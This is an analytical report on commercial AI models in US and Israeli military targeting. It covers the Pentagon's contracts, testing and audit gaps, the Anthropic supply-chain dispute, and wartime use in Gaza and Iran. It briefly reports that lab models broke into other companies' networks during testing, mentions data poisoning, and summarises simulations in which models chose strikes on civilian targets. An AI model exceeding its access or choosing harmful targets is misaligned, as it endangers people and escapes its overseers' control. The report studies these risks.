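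In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to 46, saying some of its work was redundant. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee realistic testing of new weapons and report on the results. Khlaaf told reporters that the cut "speaks for itself", according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The cut suggests that the Pentagon had made independent testing a lower priority. It is weaker evidence about the four AI contracts of July 2025, because the office mainly oversees major weapons programs and these contracts were for prototypes.

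When DefenseScoop asked how the Pentagon had vetted the four companies' models before signing, an official replied that it was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle" and would assess the models' risks during prototyping. The official wouldn't elaborate, and the reply doesn't show whether the Pentagon had already tested the models. Khlaaf said proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed and that, judging by published results, the models would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military systems.

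Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who first headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, took a position between the two. He was happy for staff to experiment with the models, but said that operational use required confidence based on both the companies' test results and the government's tests. He called the official's failure to mention test and evaluation a "missed opportunity". Khlaaf doesn't consider even experiments safe without some testing first. She warned of data extraction and of small errors in office work that carry over into intelligence and decisions.

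Of the four companies, only Anthropic answered. It cited its "rigorous safety testing", a certificate under the standard ISO/IEC 42001, and public rankings for resistance to attack and for hallucination, meaning made-up answers. It gave no details of any testing with or for the Pentagon. The standard covers how an organization manages AI, not whether a particular model works. MASK, the ranking Anthropic cited for hallucination, instead measures whether a model under pressure will contradict the answers it otherwise gives. A model can therefore pass while consistently giving a false answer. Even if every claim about its scores was accurate, Anthropic's response illustrates Khlaaf and West's complaint well.

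Shanahan also wanted to know whether the government had received the model weights, which would let it do much more of its own testing. Anthropic said it does not share them. Without control of the weights, the military may also find that the model it is using is not the one it tested. AI companies routinely update their models several times a year, whereas an aircraft maker needs approval to change a certified design. In July 2025, xAI's Grok praised Hitler after the company changed the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. Khlaaf cited the incident as evidence of how much control companies have over a model's answers.

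### What the contracts say about risk

The contracts that The Intercept published in September 2026 require the four companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The stated aim is to help the Pentagon understand the risks of upcoming models and avoid surprises. Khlaaf called it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the dangers of their own products. She said that their forecasts had offered little evidence and tended to emphasize an arms race and speculative existential risks, which served the companies' interests. She also doubted that the companies were fit for the job, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

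Builders routinely supply evidence about their own systems, and in many industries they write the safety case themselves. An AI company also knows more than anyone else about what its next model may do. The conflict of interest becomes serious if nobody independent checks the companies' forecasts, or if the companies help decide what risk is acceptable. There is some reason to worry that they will help decide this, because their contracts also call for them to "inform" the Pentagon's AI strategy.

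Another provision lets the Pentagon share benchmark data sets for military uses with the companies. This could make testing much more relevant to actual missions, but a model trained on the questions may score well without being any better at the job. The Pentagon would need to keep some questions secret to prevent this.

The released pages don't show how much independent checking there is. The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified networks.

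One OpenAI document included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had rejected this wording and that the final contract left it out. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this hours later. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft. OpenAI also said that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

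Whichever version is final, the dispute shows how differently the two sides can understand safety. An AI company may count a refusal as a safeguard that worked, while a soldier who needs a quick answer to a lawful request may count it as a dangerous failure. A low refusal rate does not measure how often the answers are right.

### The outside audits of late 2026

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The risks listed in the accord include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as well as models that break into other systems. The reported terms don't mention targeting or any other military use.

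An auditor could still find problems in a model that the military happens to use, but the accord wouldn't cover all of the Pentagon's suppliers. Of the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks, only Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. The minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until a month later, and the audits have no completion date. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

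*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive access to non-public information. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. These levels describe how thorough an audit is, not how often a system fails. Even the most thorough audit of a company wouldn't show that its model was fit for targeting unless the auditors also examined the military system and the conditions of its use, much of which is classified.

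The national security memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026 makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also orders the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version required realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but it was unclear whether the requirement covered separate software that only recommends targets.

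## What do supporters of commercial models reply, and what has wartime use shown?

The Pentagon and its supporters usually defend commercial models on grounds of quality, speed and competition. These arguments for buying the models only partly answer the AI Now Institute's points about poisoning and traceability. The wars in Gaza and Iran have since provided some evidence of how militaries use the models, but much less of how often the models are wrong.

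### The case for buying

Companies build the best models, and a military would struggle to match them. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the leading developers had spent tens of billions of dollars on their models. The Pentagon also wants the companies' people. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the July 2025 contracts would give it access to "technology and talent".

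Delay can also do harm. In *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Schogol (2026) quotes two retired generals. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said his forces left a lot of intelligence unused because they had too few analysts. Ross Coffman said China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want weapons that fire without a human decision. If enemies get faster, a military that spends years on testing may lose people it could have saved.

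The best-known figure on speed is that 20 soldiers with AI can do the targeting work of 2,000. Newcastle University (2026) traces it to a 2024 Georgetown University investigation of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which was using Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, in exercises. Palantir didn't add language models to Maven until late 2024, according to *Kill Chain*, Artificial Bureaucracy's essay on the system's history. The figure is therefore evidence for military AI in general, but only weak evidence for commercial foundation models.

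The case for commercial models is easier to make for uses other than targeting. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* cites the US Defense Logistics Agency, which counts more than 200 uses for AI. A bad forecast of spare parts may keep a truck out of service, but someone can usually correct it. RUSI still warns against treating such tools as ordinary office software, since they also shape military operations.

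CSIS argues that open models, whose weights the developer has published, would make the Pentagon less dependent on a single supplier. Anyone can run and modify such a model, so the Pentagon could hire one firm to adapt it and another to maintain it. CSIS compares this with the Army's purchase of a new assault aircraft. The Army turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because it didn't fully meet the requirements for a modular design, and chose a company that would hand over the technical data needed for maintenance.

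An open model would also let the Pentagon do much of the testing it can't do now because Anthropic refuses to share its weights. But CSIS's definition of an open model requires only that the weights be public, so the Pentagon still couldn't trace the model's training data. An adversary could also download the same model and practice attacks on it.

### Would a military-exclusive model be safer?

*Mind the Gap* recommends only that military-exclusive models be studied, and concedes that they would still make errors and could still leak data. In July 2025, however, Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that commercial models pose "a much more significant safety and security threat" than purpose-built military ones, and that "we" had warned of this before.

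The two positions are consistent if the comparison is about security, because a military that chose its own data and workers would know much more about who could have tampered with the model. They are also consistent if "purpose-built" includes narrow systems, such as a program that only identifies ships, which are easier to specify and test. But Khlaaf's 2025 statement also covers safety, and it goes further than the paper it appears to rely on, in which Khlaaf and colleagues left open whether military-exclusive models would be more accurate.

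Military models that aren't built on commercial ones are hard to find. Scale AI sells Defense Llama for military planning, but it is a version of Meta's Llama 3 tuned for military use. In November 2024, The Intercept showed weapons experts an advertisement in which Defense Llama recommended bombs for destroying a building, and they called the advice worthless. Scale replied that the example was simplified for marketing. One bad advertisement doesn't establish an error rate, but it's a poor sign that nobody caught the problem before publication.

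A closer match to a military-exclusive model is the language model that Israel's Unit 8200 was training in late 2024 on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in March 2025 that the unit wanted a model that understood spoken Arabic dialects, which commercial models handled badly. It was unclear whether the military had deployed the model, and there are no public results to compare with a commercial model's. Such a model could do its job better than a commercial one but contain far more sensitive personal data.

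Building from scratch may not prevent poisoning either. Models learn general language from enormous amounts of text, and a military would probably have to take much of it from the web. It could filter the text more carefully than a company does, but a poisoned comment on an ordinary page would still be hard to spot. Building from scratch probably makes the most sense for small models with narrow tasks, because a military can collect and check the data for those itself.

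### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon found a different reason to worry about commercial models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the timeline from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on February 26.

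On March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The restrictions also cover contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work.

The Pentagon reasonably feared that a company would decide which lawful operations its software could support, and Anthropic reasonably feared losing control over two uses it considered unacceptable. Anthropic now argues that the Pentagon can punish any contractor that refuses. The Pentagon's bargaining position was awkward because its forces were reportedly using Claude in the bombing of Iran while it was calling the model a risk.

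Replacing Claude was possible but not quick. *Kill Chain* says that swapping one language model for another often takes only a change of settings, and Maven switched within months. But the 180 days ran out on September 2, and that month about a tenth of the Pentagon's classified AI work still used Anthropic's models. Having several suppliers reduces any one company's power to halt an operation, but it doesn't help with a weakness that all the suppliers' models share.

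The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion about the risk.

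On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the same court reversed rulings for the executive branch.

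Khlaaf thinks the argument over companies' "red lines" distracts from the more basic problem that generative AI makes things up. The contract terms support this point. Anthropic's two prohibitions didn't rule out using Claude to help a person choose targets, so even full compliance would not have prevented errors in that work. The prohibitions still matter for the uses they cover, because a model accurate enough to satisfy Khlaaf could make mass surveillance worse.

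### Translation in Gaza

The best-documented wartime use of commercial models is in Gaza. Citing internal documents and interviews, the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen sharply after the October 2023 attack. The military used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and analysts could check the results against Israel's own targeting systems.

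An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP about one translation error. An Arabic word for part of a grenade launcher can also mean "payment", and the software chose the wrong meaning. The person checking the translation missed it at first, and the officer caught it by chance. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the error added people to a target list before someone noticed. The AP reported only that the error could have done so.

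The officer didn't tie this error to a particular company's model, and the AP's reporting doesn't connect a commercial model's mistake to a specific death. The Israeli military said that its analysts examine targets independently, together with senior officers. But the AP did establish that commercial AI was used in producing intelligence for targeting, which is much more than *Mind the Gap* could show in 2024.

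### Claude and Maven in Iran

The US military has confirmed that it used AI in the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped his forces sift data, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. In a sworn court declaration, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said AI had helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. In the passage that Schogol quotes, Stanley doesn't name the AI models or describe what they did.

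Two thousand targets in 96 hours averages about one every three minutes. That doesn't mean each target got three minutes of review, since many people work in parallel and militaries prepare some targets long before a war.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) says that Maven was helping with targeting in Iran and used Claude. Claude's exact role is less clear. According to *Kill Chain*, Maven finds targets by using computer vision and combining data from different sensors, while language models summarize documents and answer questions. If so, Claude wasn't detecting targets, which reduces the danger, but a bad summary could still mislead the officer who reads it.

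Maven's records, or the military's access to them, also appeared poor. In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a Central Command official said machine learning had helped find targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked about it, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been involved, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those the official had described.

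The statement was about that one strike, not the war with Iran, and the strike took place before Palantir added language models to Maven. It still supports the AI Now Institute's demand for traceability, though in a more modest form than a full history of a model's training data. To learn whether its AI is making mistakes, a military must be able to find out whether AI helped select a target.

### The school in Minab

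On the first morning of the war, American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 160 to 180, and most of the dead were young girls.

*Kill Chain* blames an outdated record. A Defense Intelligence Agency database, which had not been updated since at least 2013, still listed the building as a military facility. The building had been walled off from a neighboring Revolutionary Guard compound and had become a school. The essay says that Maven processed the list containing this entry, but it does not identify any part of the decision that Claude made.

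In August, Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that it was still unclear whether AI had been involved, so the Minab case is not evidence that a commercial model selected a school. If the database explanation is right, people could have made the same mistake without AI, though faster processing would have left them less time to notice it.

*V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran* (benvanroo) asks whether a language model might instead prevent the next such strike. A model could, for example, compare an old database entry with recent maps and local web pages, and flag the school. This seems feasible, and using a model only to stop strikes is much safer than using it to recommend them. Someone would still have to show that the model catches enough errors, and that analysts don't treat the absence of a flag as proof that a building is a legitimate target.

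### How errors combine

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute and Airwars published *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual report that follows a target through a series of AI systems. The kill chain is fictitious, so the report illustrates how an error could spread but isn't evidence that one has in a real strike.

Suppose one system identifies a vehicle, another translates a phone call, a third connects the caller to the vehicle, and a fourth ranks it as a target. If each is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all four will be right only about 66% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power). At 95% each, the figure is about 81%. The 90% and 95% rates are invented, and the calculation holds only if no later stage corrects an earlier one.

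Errors are often not independent, which can be worse because several checks may rely on the same bad fact. *Kill Chain* describes a 1999 case in which the CIA had the street address of a Yugoslav government agency and guessed its location from outdated maps. The resulting strike hit the Chinese embassy, 440 meters away, and killed three journalists. Each review had relied on the one before, so the reviewers mistook one repeated error for independent confirmation.

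Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that these systems have a baseline accuracy of 30% to 60%, and said this was not much different from indiscriminate targeting. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in desert terrain, where weather can quickly change the landscape. But that figure measures image recognition in difficult conditions, and calculating the share of strikes that hit the wrong people would also require knowing which identifications reviewers rejected.

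### Simulated wars

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested what commercial models do when they choose the targets. In each simulation, one model controlled all six fictional countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each turn, the model chose three actions for each country from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, with five each on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals, and "dual-use" targets such as power stations. Each of three models ran 30 simulations, split between settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

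| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The share of simulations with a strike on a civilian target was significantly higher for Llama than for either of the other models. Only Llama and Gemini differed significantly in the number of civilian strikes, and no models differed significantly in dual-use strikes. The models also chose targets with higher expected death tolls as the conflict went on. Drinkall estimated the toll for each civilian and dual-use target from three past attacks, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

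Six countries each took three actions a turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions in total. Even Llama's civilian strikes were only about 1.4% of these, which is still alarming when the list includes bombing a refugee camp. But half the options were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. The models are also old now.

The test is more useful as a method than as a prediction. It shows that the choice of model can matter a lot. The Pentagon could run a version using current models and its own rules of engagement, with experienced officers as a baseline.

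### Is human review enough?

Supporters of commercial models usually reply that a person makes the decision. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Schogol that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Khlaaf considers the distinction between decision support systems and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.

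The strongest wartime evidence for her view concerns Lavender, which isn't a foundation model. One Israeli intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The missed translation in Gaza is a smaller example, in which the reviewer's whole job was to check the software's work.

American reviewers may face similar pressure. By 2024 the stated goal for Maven was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. *Kill Chain* calculates that each member of a team of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision. That's enough time to reject an obvious mistake, but probably not to find out that a building has become a school. Neither Cooper nor Stanley said how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations, which would be more informative than the time they have.

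Automation bias isn't inevitable. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it somewhat, while those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much. The effect leveled off among people who knew more. This is a reason to train reviewers well, although the participants were members of the public who weren't under the pressure of war.

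In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should judge AI by how much control people actually have over the whole system rather than by whether a human is in the loop. According to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026), more than 200 civil society groups and advocates go further. They doubt that human review is a real safeguard and want militaries to stop using AI in kill chains immediately.

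DiNapoli's question is the better one, because review clearly can work under the right conditions. *Kill Chain* cites a study of the air operations center for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where British officers led some of the shifts. These officers took longer, questioned more strikes and sometimes held back an operation that was moving too fast. Their shifts had no friendly fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. They also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so their caution may not explain the whole difference. But they had the time and authority to say no, and a military that buys AI mainly for speed will be tempted to reduce that time.
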